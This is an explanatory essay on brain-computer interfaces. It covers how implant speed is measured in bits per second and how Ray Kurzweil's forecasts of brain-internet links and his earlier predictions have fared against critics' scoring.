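# Kurzweil's forecast of brains connected to the internet, and the case that external tools already extend thought

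## What a brain-computer interface does and how its speed is measured

A brain-computer interface passes signals between the brain and a computer without using muscles or senses in the normal way. A person with paralysis can use one to move a cursor or spell out a message by attempting a movement that their body no longer carries out. Jacques Vidal, a professor at the University of California, coined the term in 1973, according to *iHuman*, the Royal Society's 2019 survey of the field. Most work on implants since then has served people who have lost speech, movement or hearing. Some engineers and writers also want a link that would let healthy people think together with machines.

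The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer. Since 1999 he has predicted that people will connect their brains directly to computers and merge with artificial intelligence, which he now expects in the 2030s and 2040s. He wants to extend the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which handles much of perception, language and planning. Remote computers would act as further layers, and a person would use them as easily as memory. On his account, human thought would then grow as computers were added to the network, instead of being limited by the size of the skull.

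The rival claim is that people have already extended their thinking with ordinary tools. A notebook holds what its owner would otherwise have to remember, and some philosophers even count it as a literal part of the owner's mind. A phone finds the route, and an AI assistant drafts, calculates and looks things up. People use these tools through their eyes, ears, fingers and voice, which are slow channels, but a ten-word request can bring back a page of analysis, so the slowness may matter little. On this view, a direct link to the brain would save a few seconds of typing and talking and add little else.

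Much of the disagreement is therefore about bandwidth, the amount of information a link carries per second. In a remark reprinted by the Royal Society, Mary Lou Jepsen, head of the technology company Openwater, makes the engineers' complaint that the brain's input is pretty good but its "output is constrained by our tongues and jaws moving and us typing". Whether she is right depends on how fast people speak and type, how fast an implant is, and whether the same unit can measure both.

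### Reading from neurons and writing to them

The brain has around 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another across junctions called synapses. A neuron signals by firing a pulse called an action potential, or spike, in which its voltage jumps and falls back within about a millisecond. An electrode, a small conductor, picks up the spike if it is close enough to the cell. It also picks up the local field potential, a slower wave that sums the currents of many neurons. Each contact that records or stimulates counts as one channel, and a channel may pick up spikes from several neurons or none.

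Reading means recording this activity and decoding it. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, worked with three people who had 96-channel arrays in the hand area of the motor cortex, the part of the neocortex that commands movement. The researchers filtered the recordings to keep the spikes and the highest-frequency part of the field potentials. For two of the participants, calibration began with a cursor that moved by itself while they attempted to move along with it, which gave the researchers matched pairs of neural activity and intended movement. They used such pairs to build a decoder, a program that turned new activity into cursor movement. For two of the three, a second program detected the pattern that meant a click. The method needs only a steady relation between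 the pattern of activity and the attempted movement, so nobody had to know what any single neuron stood for.

Writing to the brain means stimulating it to put information in. The most common device that does this is the cochlear implant, which more than 400,000 people had by 2019. A microphone picks up sound, a processor converts it to electrical signals, and electrodes in the inner ear pass them to the auditory nerve. In deep brain stimulation, long electrodes send pulses to regions that control movement, which eases the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Some epilepsy implants both read and write, detecting an oncoming seizure and delivering a pulse to stop it. Kurzweil's forecast requires signals in both directions, and the inward signals would have to carry ideas, which are far more complex than the sounds and pulses these devices deliver.

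### Where the electrodes sit

Electrodes placed closer to neurons can pick up more of their activity but require more invasive surgery. Arrays inside the cortex are the only type that detects spikes from individual neurons. To place them, a surgeon must open the skull and cut through the dura, the membrane beneath it. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* reports a small risk of infection and tissue damage, and adds that decoders that rely on spikes usually need frequent recalibration because the signals drift.

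Electrodes can also lie on the surface of the cortex, an arrangement called electrocorticography. The surgeon still opens the skull, but nothing pierces the brain. A contact there records field potentials from large populations of neurons spread over several cubic millimetres, according to the review *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*. An array inside the cortex can distinguish individual neurons.

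A third route goes through the blood vessels. The Stentrode, made by the company Synchron, is a mesh tube 40 millimetres long that carries 16 electrodes. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* describes how the surgical team feeds the tube up through the jugular vein and lets it expand inside a large vein beside the motor cortex. This avoids opening the skull, but the electrodes must record through the vessel wall, and only from places where a suitable vein runs.

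The usual way to record from outside the skull is electroencephalography, or EEG, in which a cap holds electrodes against the scalp. It carries virtually no risk of injury. But the skull and scalp weaken the signal and spread it sideways, and *Preserving Motor Features by Alternative Re‐Referencing to Remove Heart Artifact* gives the resolution as roughly 10 millimetres and 50 milliseconds. A spike lasts about one millisecond, so EEG cannot pick out individual spikes. Two other external methods need bulkier equipment. Magnetoencephalography senses the magnetic fields of the brain's currents, and functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons' activity.

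### Bits per second

A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one item out of eight settles three such choices, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and in general a pick among N equal options carries log₂ N bits. The usual cursor test shows a grid of squares, marks one at random, and has the user select it, again and again. Pandarinath and colleagues scored this test by the achieved bit rate:

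B = log₂(N − 1) × max(C − W, 0) / t

Here N is the number of squares, C the number of correct selections, W the number of wrong ones and t the time in seconds. Every wrong selection cancels a correct one, because on a real keyboard the user would need another keystroke to delete it. The formula uses N − 1 because one key must be the delete key, which adds nothing to the message. If errors outnumber correct selections, the rate is zero.

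If a user makes 30 correct and 2 wrong selections in 60 seconds on a screen with 36 keys, the net count is 28. Each net selection counts as log₂ 35 bits, or about 5.13, so the speed is 5.13 × 28 / 60, or about 2.4 bits per second. The three participants in the 2017 study averaged 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second.

Many papers use a different quantity, the information transfer rate, which Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues popularised from 1998. Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, set out the formula for one selection among V options when the user is right with probability P:

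I = log₂ V + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) / (V − 1))

The first term of Wolpaw's formula is the information an error-free selection would carry. The other two are negative and subtract the uncertainty caused by errors. The formula assumes that all options are equally likely and that errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. Multiplying by the number of selections per second gives the bit rate, which for the 36-key example is also about 2.4 bits per second. The two measures diverge when accuracy falls. With 16 right and 16 wrong selections, the achieved bit rate is zero, but Wolpaw's formula gives about 0.86 bits per second, because selections that are right half the time still carry some information, although nobody could comfortably type with them. A bit rate quoted without its formula is therefore hard to interpret, especially for an inaccurate decoder.

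Whether a given rate is good depends on the user. Neuralink (2024), the implant company that Elon Musk co-founded, reported 8.0 bits per second for its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, and about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. Arbaugh is paralysed, so for him the implant is restoration of a lost ability, and the fair comparison is with what he could do before he had it. An engineer with the same implant would be slightly slower than with a mouse, which costs a few dollars and needs no surgery. Augmentation, which gives a healthy person an ability beyond the normal, has to beat the hand and the voice. In 2019 the Royal Society found no implanted device in non-medical use outside research. Most participants in the public discussions it commissioned were also more favourable towards interfaces that restore a lost ability than towards those that improve a healthy memory.

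### From words to bits

The information in text has to be counted differently, because letters are far from equally likely. After "the roo", nearly all readers would expect "m", and a letter that everybody expects carries almost no information. Claude Shannon measured this effect in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He took samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and had a reader guess the next letter or space until the guess was right. When the reader could see the 100 preceding letters, the first guess was correct 80 times out of 100. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry 4.76 bits. From the guesses, Shannon calculated that printed English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, or about one.

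The figure of roughly one bit per character has held up well for short stretches of English, but it is probably too high for a long, coherent document. Large language models do the same task as Shannon's guessers, since they are trained to predict the next piece of text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the models' estimates fall within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context. The estimates keep falling as context increases to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off for ordinary web text.

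Typing tests count a word as five characters. At one bit per character, speech at 150 words a minute is 750 characters a minute, or about 12.5 bits per second. Shannon's bounds would give a range of 7.5 to 16 bits per second. Dividing words per minute by 12 gives the same conversion, so a typist at 60 words a minute produces about 5 bits per second. These values are close to 10 bits per second, the rate that *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) reports from a recent survey of many kinds of human behaviour.

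Implants are further behind speech than a comparison of Arbaugh's 8.0 bits per second with speech's 12.5 would suggest, because the two figures measure different things. The best performer in the 2017 study reached 3.7 bits per second on the grid, where every target was random and worth about five bits. Using the same implant to copy English sentences, he typed 39.2 correct characters a minute. That is about eight words a minute, or 0.65 bits per second by Shannon's estimate. Most of the gap comes from the keyboard, which requires a full selection even for a letter that is easy to guess. Software that predicts words can recover part of the loss, but a cursor's bit rate is still closer to an upper limit on how fast its user can communicate in words than to a measure of that speed.

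### Word error rate and vocabulary

Reports on devices that decode speech usually give two measures, words per minute and word error rate. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the speaker intended. Suppose someone means "could you please bring me a glass of cold water" and the screen shows "could you bring me a class of cold water today". The decoder left out "please", changed "glass" to "class" and added "today", so the rate is 3 in 10, or 30%. A nurse would still understand the request. Showing "I do now want surgery" in place of "I do not want surgery" gives a lower error rate, 20%, but reverses the meaning.

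The rate also leaves out words the device cannot produce. Jayalath and colleagues illustrate this with a user who may want any of 1,000 equally likely words. A decoder that can produce only 50 of them and never errs conveys an average of 0.28 bits per intended word, because 95% of the time the word the user wants is not among the 50. A decoder that can produce all 1,000 and is right half the time conveys 3.98 bits, despite its lower accuracy.

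Real systems show the same pattern. Jayalath and colleagues estimate that a 50-word version of the decoder in a 2023 study by Francis Willett and colleagues conveyed 6.4% of the information in the words of everyday spoken English, while a 125,000-word version conveyed 72.0%. Measured against the short list of core words that carers use with people who cannot speak, the 50-word version conveyed 40.4%, so a small vocabulary can serve a patient well at the bedside even if it is inadequate for conversation.

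### Why more electrodes do not mean proportionally more information

Companies often advertise the number of channels in an implant. One with 1,000 channels, each sampled 20,000 times a second at 10 bits a sample, generates 200 million bits per second, but its user may steer a cursor at only 8 bits per second. Nearly all of the difference is noise, repetition, and activity unrelated to the cursor. The signal for an intended movement is faint and spread over many cells, so recording from more channels gives a better estimate of it. Extra channels don't increase the number of movements the user intends.

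An interface's speed can also be measured by the information a decoder could in principle extract, which falls between the raw data and the user's message. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, measured this for an implant made by the company Paradromics. They played rapid sequences of pure tones to sheep, recorded from the auditory cortex and had a neural network identify each tone, according to the abstract of *SONIC*, the fuller account of the method. The link carried over 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and still more than 100 when they cut the delay to 11. Delay also matters because a synthetic voice that lags is hard to talk with. The same team gives figures of about 10 bits per second for electrodes on the brain's surface and about 1 for electrodes in blood vessels. The order fits the physics, but the numbers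 come from a competitor of the firms that make those devices.

Two hundred bits per second is about sixteen times the rate of speech, but the comparison is too favorable to the implant. The experimenters chose the tones, so the signal did not carry anything the sheep meant to express. The test shows that the hardware would not limit the speed if a person had that much to send.

Jiang, a biomedical engineer in Shanghai, argues that a person probably would not, or at least that gains in expression will trail further and further behind gains in hardware. Jiang presents no experiment and concedes that nobody has measured how fast plans and meanings form inside the head. The most concrete point in the paper is that users need time to consent to what the link sends. Speech areas are also active when someone reads silently, imagines a conversation or holds back a retort, and a decoder with wider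 access picks up more of this activity. The user then has to choose which words go out, which lowers the link's effective speed.

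## Kurzweil's dated predictions, 1999 to 2026

Kurzweil published the forecast in 1999, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One chapter describes life in 2029, when implants connect directly to the brain and improve memory and reasoning. In a version of the 2029 list in Computer Graphics World (2000), engineers have "perfected" direct neural pathways "for high-bandwidth connection to the human brain", and a range of implants is "becoming available". The Christian Science Monitor's review, *'Human' machines* (1999), highlighted a bolder prediction that most people would have implants in the 2020s to improve their senses, memory and creativity.

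Kurzweil (1999) spelled out the idea that December in a business magazine article, *The Web Within Us*. Doctors were already using implants to treat Parkinson's disease, and neuroscientists at Emory University had recently put an electrode into the brain of a paralysed stroke patient, who could now communicate through a PC. He predicted that in the 2020s such implants "will not be just for people with disabilities". They would improve perception, memory and logical thinking and "plug us directly into the Web". By 2030, visiting a website would mean entering a virtual world, with the implants supplying the signals that normally come from the senses.

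The article also describes nanobots, Kurzweil's word for robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries. He expected them to be feasible by 2030. Billions of them would scan the brain from inside and later extend it.

By 2005 Kurzweil saw nanobots as the main route into the brain. He argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that a surgeon can put an implant in only one place or a few, whereas nanobots could occupy billions of positions. They would enter through the bloodstream without surgery and leave on command. He now thought the technology would be viable in the 2020s, a little earlier than he had said in 1999, and called that a conservative estimate. Their most important use, "circa-2030", would be to expand the mind. They would first add fast wireless connections to the brain's hundred trillion slow ones, and also let one brain communicate with another. In a C-SPAN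 interview in November 2006 he again predicted that machines would enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2020s.

In the rest of his 2005 timetable, Kurzweil predicted that by the early 2030s people would have done away with the heart, lungs, stomach and most other organs. By the end of that decade, most human thinking would be nonbiological. The Singularity would come around 2045, when people would have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence so far that nobody today can picture the result.

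### The 2030s

In 2013 Brian O'Keefe of *Fortune* asked Kurzweil when the average person would have a brain connected to computers. Kurzweil said that phones are already "brain extenders", then answered, "I would say the 2030s." He told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that devices the size of blood cells would go into the brain and connect it wirelessly to the cloud. He thinks the neocortex consists of some 300 million copies of one small module, each made of about 100 neurons and able to learn and recognise a pattern. Someone doing a hard search could borrow a billion or ten billion more modules for a few seconds. People would choose among many kinds of enhancement as they choose apps. By the late 2030s there would be some conservative combinations of enhancements, for memory and the immune system, "that everyone uses".

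He kept to that decade in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), whose first chapter gives the 2030s as the time to "connect the upper ranges of our neocortices to the cloud". He writes that the nonbiological parts of a mind will then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological parts, and that the gain will be many millions by 2045. In the introduction, he gives a nearer date for simple brain-computer interfaces, which he expects to affect daily life much as smartphones do "during the coming decade". He also expects an AI to pass the Turing test in 2029, meaning that a person exchanging text with it could not tell it from a human. He treats that as the start of the era in which people merge with their machines.

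Looser statements from the same period put the link later. The publisher's description of the 2024 book says that people will be able to connect their brains directly with AI "by 2045". In a *Wired* interview that NAB Amplify, a media-industry site, reported in 2024, Kurzweil talked about putting AI connections inside the brain "once we get past the singularity". The 2030s is the fairer date to hold him to because the book is his considered version, but the interview alone suggests a date at least ten years later.

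### Which dates moved

Two of Kurzweil's dates have not changed. In 1999 he predicted human-level AI for 2029, and he repeated that date in 2005, 2013 and 2024. *Ray Kurzweil*, an online collection of his statements from 2022 to 2025, includes the same prediction. Since 2005 he has predicted the Singularity for about 2045.

Kurzweil's date for linking healthy people's brains to computers has slipped by roughly ten years in a quarter of a century. In 1999 he predicted the 2020s, in 2005 about 2030, and from 2013 on the 2030s. The predicted date is still closer now than it was in 1999, because the delay is shorter than the time that has passed.

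The 1999 version of Kurzweil's forecast, that most people would have a neural implant in the 2020s, has until the end of 2029 but is unlikely to come true. Surgeons would have to operate on hundreds of millions of people in the rich countries alone within three years.

Kurzweil pushed back the date that depends on getting hardware into living people, but he has never had to change his AI dates, which depend on computers and software.

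### Four claims that can be checked

"Merging with AI" is too vague to score. The forecast does, however, contain four claims that someone could check.

The first is that a direct link exists. The Emory patient shows that this was already true when Kurzweil wrote, so he deserves little credit for predicting it.

The second is that the link works both ways. His early evidence was the neuron transistor, an electronic device from Germany's Max Planck Institute that can detect a nearby neuron firing, make it fire, or stop it from firing, without touching it. At a symposium in 2000 (*Information Technology Symposium*, 2000), he imagined sending billions of them into the brain. By 2005 he could add that researchers had used the device to control a living leech from a personal computer. This was good evidence that signals can cross in both directions, but moving a leech is much simpler than putting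 a thought into a person, because the experimenter only has to know which neuron drives which muscle.

The third claim is that healthy people use the link. The test should be whether people with no medical need choose a device outside a research trial. Kurzweil expects them to adopt the technology after patients do. In 2005 he wrote that medicine is only the early-adoption phase, and that "there will be no barriers" to wider use once the technologies are established.

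The fourth claim, that the link raises intelligence, matters most and is the easiest to test badly. A person linked to a powerful AI would answer harder questions than the same person alone, but so would a person with a laptop. A fair test would give two people the same AI, one through the implant and the other through a screen and microphone, and credit the implant only with the difference in their results.

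Kurzweil's dates for the last three claims have moved as follows.

| Claim | 1999 | 2005 | 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The link works both ways | By 2030 | 2020s to about 2030 | 2030s | 2030s |
| Healthy people use it | 2020s | About 2030 | 2030s, "everyone" by the late 2030s | Simple devices in the coming decade, links to the cloud in the 2030s |
| It raises intelligence | 2020s | About 2030 | 2030s | 2030s, millions-fold by 2045 |

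### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil gets his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Information technologies get exponentially cheaper, he argues, because each advance makes the next one easier to design. For example, engineers use this year's computers to lay out next year's chips. Most people miss the effect because they assume change will continue at its recent rate. In a passage quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he says the 21st century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress" than a hundred.

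The best-known case is Moore's law, the steady shrinking of the transistors on a chip. Kurzweil regards it as part of a longer trend. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said four "paradigms" preceded it, beginning with the electromechanical machines that processed the 1890 US census. He expects another technology to take over when transistors can shrink no further.

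Kurzweil now estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 16 months. At that rate, it would have doubled 13.5 times in the 216 months from 2005 to 2023, a gain of about 11,600 times (2^13.5). This is close to his own figure for the period, about 11,200.

These figures agree less well with what he used to say. In 1999 he wrote that growth was accelerating, with the doubling time falling from three years to two and then to one. He was still giving one year in January, 2006, when he told ACM Ubiquity (2006) to expect a billionfold gain in 25 years. Doubling every year for eighteen years would have given a gain of about 260,000, which is 23 times what he reports. At sixteen months a doubling, a billionfold gain takes 40 years. Computing has kept getting exponentially cheaper, but on his own numbers the acceleration has stopped. He has still kept his 2045 date. One could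 defend that because total computing power also depends on how much people spend on it, and spending on AI has soared.

The same arithmetic explains the multiples in the 2024 book. A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years. So if computers add thousands of times the brain's capacity in the early 2030s, extending the price trend gives millions of times by about 2045. Neither figure depends on how well the link works, and both rest on the assumption that intelligence rises as much as computing power does.

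Kurzweil has three reasons for thinking the law also covers the brain. He wrote in 2005 that every aspect of brain scanning was improving exponentially, so scientists would soon see how the brain's circuits work. He also expected mechanical parts to shrink along with electronic ones, so he extended his forecasts from chips to nanobots. And he thinks the neocortex is simple in design. If it runs 300 million copies of one algorithm, a computer running the same algorithm could extend it. He conceded to O'Keefe that this last idea conflicts with much of neuroscience, which holds that different regions work in different ways.

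### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized the part of the singularity argument that depends on biology. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) accepted that such a singularity might happen one day, but thought it was a very long way off because it requires the software of intelligence as well as faster hardware. AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists the ways they saw of getting that software: understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, or building something equivalent from scratch.

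Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration in neuroscience, and that science doesn't accelerate on demand. Breakthroughs come at irregular intervals, between long stretches of laboratory work. The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. Their main example was the brain. In a passage that The Dish (2011) reprinted in *The Pace Of Progress*, they wrote that the closer scientists look at it, the more variation between neurons they find.

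Kurzweil replied within days, complaining that Allen cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the 2005 book, whose title Allen had parodied. "It appears that he has not actually read the book," Kurzweil (2011) wrote in *Kurzweil responds*.

Kurzweil does answer the complexity brake in the book. He argued that more detail does not always mean more difficulty, because the lower levels of a system are often more complicated than the higher ones. A single insulin-producing cell in the pancreas is enormously complex, yet a model of how the whole organ regulates insulin is much simpler than a full model of the cell. He thought the same was true of the brain. To copy how a region works, researchers would need the basic pattern of its wiring and the behaviour of its few types of neuron, and could ignore most individual connections.

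The complexity brake has failed as a forecast about AI. Engineers trained large neural networks on vast amounts of text and got systems that write, program and reason, without a scientific theory of cognition. Their approach is closest to the route Allen and Greaves listed as building from scratch. It wasn't quite the route Kurzweil favored in 1999, when he called reverse-engineering the brain "the most compelling scenario", but he was roughly right about the date, unlike Allen and Greaves.

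The objection has more force against linking a brain to the internet. An engineer building a machine that can reason may ignore the brain altogether, but one connecting that machine to a person has to deal with the brain as it is, including all the variation that Allen and Greaves described. A decoder that reads the brain can partly get around this variation by learning from examples. Writing an idea into the neocortex is harder to learn that way, because the experimenter would need to know which pattern of stimulation produces the idea in that particular person, and could find out only from the person's own report.

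### What cheaper computing speeds up

Kurzweil's best evidence from outside computing is the price of reading a human genome, which he says has fallen by about 99.997 percent since his 2005 book. That makes it about 33,000 times cheaper, a bigger improvement than computing made over the same period. His law of accelerating returns can therefore apply to biology, at least where the work consists of reading molecules in bulk and processing the data. Decoding neural signals is partly this kind of work, and better software does help with it.

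Other problems get harder as fast as the tools get better. The New England Skeptical Society (2010) illustrated this by supposing that each further 1% of improvement is ten times as hard as the last. Computers that double in power every sixteen months take about four and a half years to become ten times as powerful, so exponential growth in computing power would produce only linear progress, at one percentage point every four and a half years. The Society's example was speech recognition, which had stalled at the time but has since become routine on phones, so a problem can seem to follow this pattern for years until a new method overcomes it.

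The speed of implants gives a rough test of Kurzweil's forecast. The best participant in the 2017 cursor study reached 3.7 bits per second, and Neuralink's first participant reached 8.0 in 2024, a little more than double. Over those seven years, computing power per dollar would have grown 38-fold at Kurzweil's rate. The comparison is harsh, because it sets one person against another and because even a computer mouse reaches only about 10 bits per second. Even so, these figures don't resemble the growth he describes in computing.

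Kurzweil could plot the price of computing from 1939 because people were buying computers, but he has no such curve for nanobots because nobody sells a robot that enters the brain through a capillary. In 2005, the signs of progress he offered included four major conferences on building devices the size of blood cells. When he returned to the idea in 2024, *We Are the Borg*, a review in The American Scholar, described the method as "yet-to-be-invented". Extending a trend in chip prices to nanobots assumes that making them is mainly a problem of computation, which Kurzweil has not shown.

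A brain implant has to survive for years in warm, salty, moving tissue that may scar around it, and engineers can learn whether it lasts five years in people only by leaving it in people for five years. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that self-improving AI and nanotechnology will mature together in the 2030s, so he could reply that AI will do much of the designing. If AI proposes better materials and rules out bad ones by simulation, engineers will need fewer attempts, but each trial in people will still take as long as its follow-up. Two consecutive five-year trials would take up the 2030s, and a patient who cannot speak has far more reason to join the first than a healthy person with a phone does.

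## How Kurzweil's earlier predictions scored

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has chapters set in 2009 and 2019, and several people have checked the predictions in them against what happened. The share judged correct ranges from 7% to 94%, depending on the scorer and the list of predictions used.

Kurzweil gave himself the highest scores. In January 2010 a blogger, Michael Anissimov, listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that the book had made 108 predictions for that year and that 89 were entirely correct. Another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. Three were partly correct, two were about ten years early, and one was wrong, though he said he had meant it as a joke. Counting the first two groups as correct gave him 94%, as IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) reported.

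In October he published a full review, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). He counted 147 predictions in the same chapter and marked 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His score fell to 86%, mainly because the partly correct group had grown from 3 to 17.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, was unhappy with the ratings he found online and recruited nine volunteers to make new ones. He split the 2009 chapter into 172 statements, which each volunteer rated in a random order on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, report that 27% of the 531 ratings were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false". The volunteers could not decide on 11%. In total, 42% of the ratings were favourable and 46% unfavourable.

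That is only about three ratings per statement, and one volunteer rated all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the ratings. But giving each volunteer equal weight changed the percentages by only about one point. A separate group on a volunteering site called Youtopia was harsher, with 30% favourable and 57% unfavourable, according to Armstrong's first write-up, *Assessing Kurzweil*. Armstrong gave that result less weight because the Youtopia test was neither blinded nor randomised.

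In 2020 he repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and 34 volunteers gave 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. About 12% of the ratings were "true", 12% "weakly true" and 15% "weakly false", and half were "false". Kurzweil's predictions were much less accurate twenty years ahead than ten years ahead.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, gave Kurzweil the lowest score. Luu had seen people repeat the 86% figure and tested it on Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which draws on several books and goes back to 1985. He judged 4 of 59 correct, or 7%. Including a few borderline cases raises the score to 7 of 62, or 11%.

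| Scorer | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | about 24% | about 65% |
| Luu | 59 for various years | 7% | 93% |

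Armstrong's results can also support a milder judgement. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, places Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive overall but with some notable hits. Karnofsky had commissioned a study of three science fiction writers' non-fiction predictions. When ambiguous cases and near misses are excluded, Isaac Asimov got 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. If undecided ratings are excluded for Kurzweil too, he gets 48% for 2009 and about 27% for 2019. He did about as well as Clarke at ten years and worse than Heinlein at twenty, although the writers' predictions looked at least thirty years ahead. The comparison is rough because different people judged the predictions and Kurzweil's may have been bolder.

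### Why the scores differ

Kurzweil's leniency about dates explains less of the gap than one might expect. He argues that his predictions were for decades, so one that comes true a year or two late is still essentially correct. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet a combined $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil concedes that Kapor will win the money if a computer first passes in 2033, but he thinks his own vision will still have been essentially right. Armstrong's volunteers also allowed some leeway, counting a prediction for 2009 as true if it had come true by 2011. Kurzweil's own score would still be 78% without the 12 predictions he rated essentially correct.

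The bigger difference is over words like "common". Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be commonly used by 2009. He marked this correct because most chips of certain types, such as camera image sensors, were built that way. John Rennie, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, called them a niche product. Rennie is right on the ordinary meaning of "commonly used", since a market survey he cited expected three-dimensional chips to reach only about 6% of the non-memory semiconductor market by 2015.

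Kurzweil also defended his prediction of displays that project images into the eye by pointing out that he had never said they would be common. But if a few examples are enough to make a forecast correct, some of his were already true when he made them. Luu notes that pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999.

Kurzweil's score also depends on how the scorer splits the text into predictions. In the book, he predicts that intelligent roads will be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads will still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true, so Kurzweil got half credit for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same. Splitting can also lower his score, because one mistaken assumption can lead to a series of false statements.

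Luu also objects that Armstrong's method of adding up all the ratings measures how often volunteers chose "true" rather than the share of predictions that were true. When he instead averaged the ratings for each 2019 statement, only 3 of the 105 came out as "true" and 32 as "false". The objection is sound, but averaging is a strict test because a few dissenters can lower the score of a statement that most volunteers accepted. Another reader removed the volunteers who had skipped many statements and found that "true" was the most common rating for 14 of the 105. The same data can therefore give Kurzweil a score of 3% or 13%, not counting statements rated "weakly true".

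### One prediction under different rules

Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 computers with high-resolution screens would range in size "from rings and pins and credit cards" up to a thin book. He marked this essentially correct. He offered no example of a ring, but his evidence included e-readers, a wrist computer, and the iPod nano, which was not much larger than a credit card and which people wore on their clothes.

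Luu scored Wikipedia's paraphrase of the prediction, which says that people use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. He marked it wrong because the sizes are joined with "and", and he thought only the book-sized computers existed. The paraphrase leaves out the high-resolution screen, which makes the prediction easier to meet, but it adds the requirement that people use the devices, which makes it harder.

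A scorer who treated each size as a separate statement might mark the book true, the credit card weakly true, the pin weakly false and the ring false, for half marks overall. Armstrong told his first volunteers to judge whether a prediction would have been useful to someone in 1999 who was planning for the future. A manufacturer who read this one would have done well investing in small screens and badly investing in rings, so "weakly true" seems about right.

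Kurzweil's rules therefore give him full credit for the sentence, Luu's give him none, and the other two fall in between. Luu's count is a fair test of whether a reader can rely on Kurzweil's sentences as he wrote them, and it shows that a reader can't. Armstrong's scale is better for judging whether he has any foresight, because it allows for partial success and the judges weren't grading their own work. Armstrong and colleagues called 42% impressive for predictions this specific. They were much less impressed by Kurzweil's self-assessment, which suggested to them that he doesn't learn well from his mistakes.

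### Which predictions failed

A score also depends on how hard the predictions were. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told the 2020 volunteers to ignore difficulty, so a prediction that people will breathe oxygen would count as true. The statement with the best average rating was that the human underclass would still be an issue in 2019. The next best, which was harder to foresee in 1999, was that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases stored their every move.

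Luu thinks Kurzweil's correct predictions are mostly dull, such as the one that there would be no global economic collapse, so having many of them doesn't make up for the bold ones he got wrong. But Luu also marks as wrong the prediction that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019, because genetic algorithms, which evolve a solution by trial and selection, never became that important. Neural networks did, and Kurzweil deserves some credit for that.

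A reader who had graded the 2009 predictions suggested that Kurzweil overestimates change in hardware and biology and does much better on software. The results of the 2019 predictions partly support this.

Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality scored worst. The volunteers agreed completely on only five of the 105 statements, all about virtual reality, and rated all five false. Kurzweil had predicted that people would routinely see each other in three dimensions on phone calls and might be unable to tell whether someone was really in the room. Suits or booths would reproduce touch convincingly, and many people would prefer virtual sex even with their partner nearby. By 2019, nobody had built hardware that could simulate sight and touch this convincingly.

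The biological forecasts also failed. In his 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that life expectancy would pass one hundred by 2019. It was 78.9 years in the United States, according to the blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019). In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu checked the claim about the current rate and found a rise of 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide rise coming from poor countries catching up.

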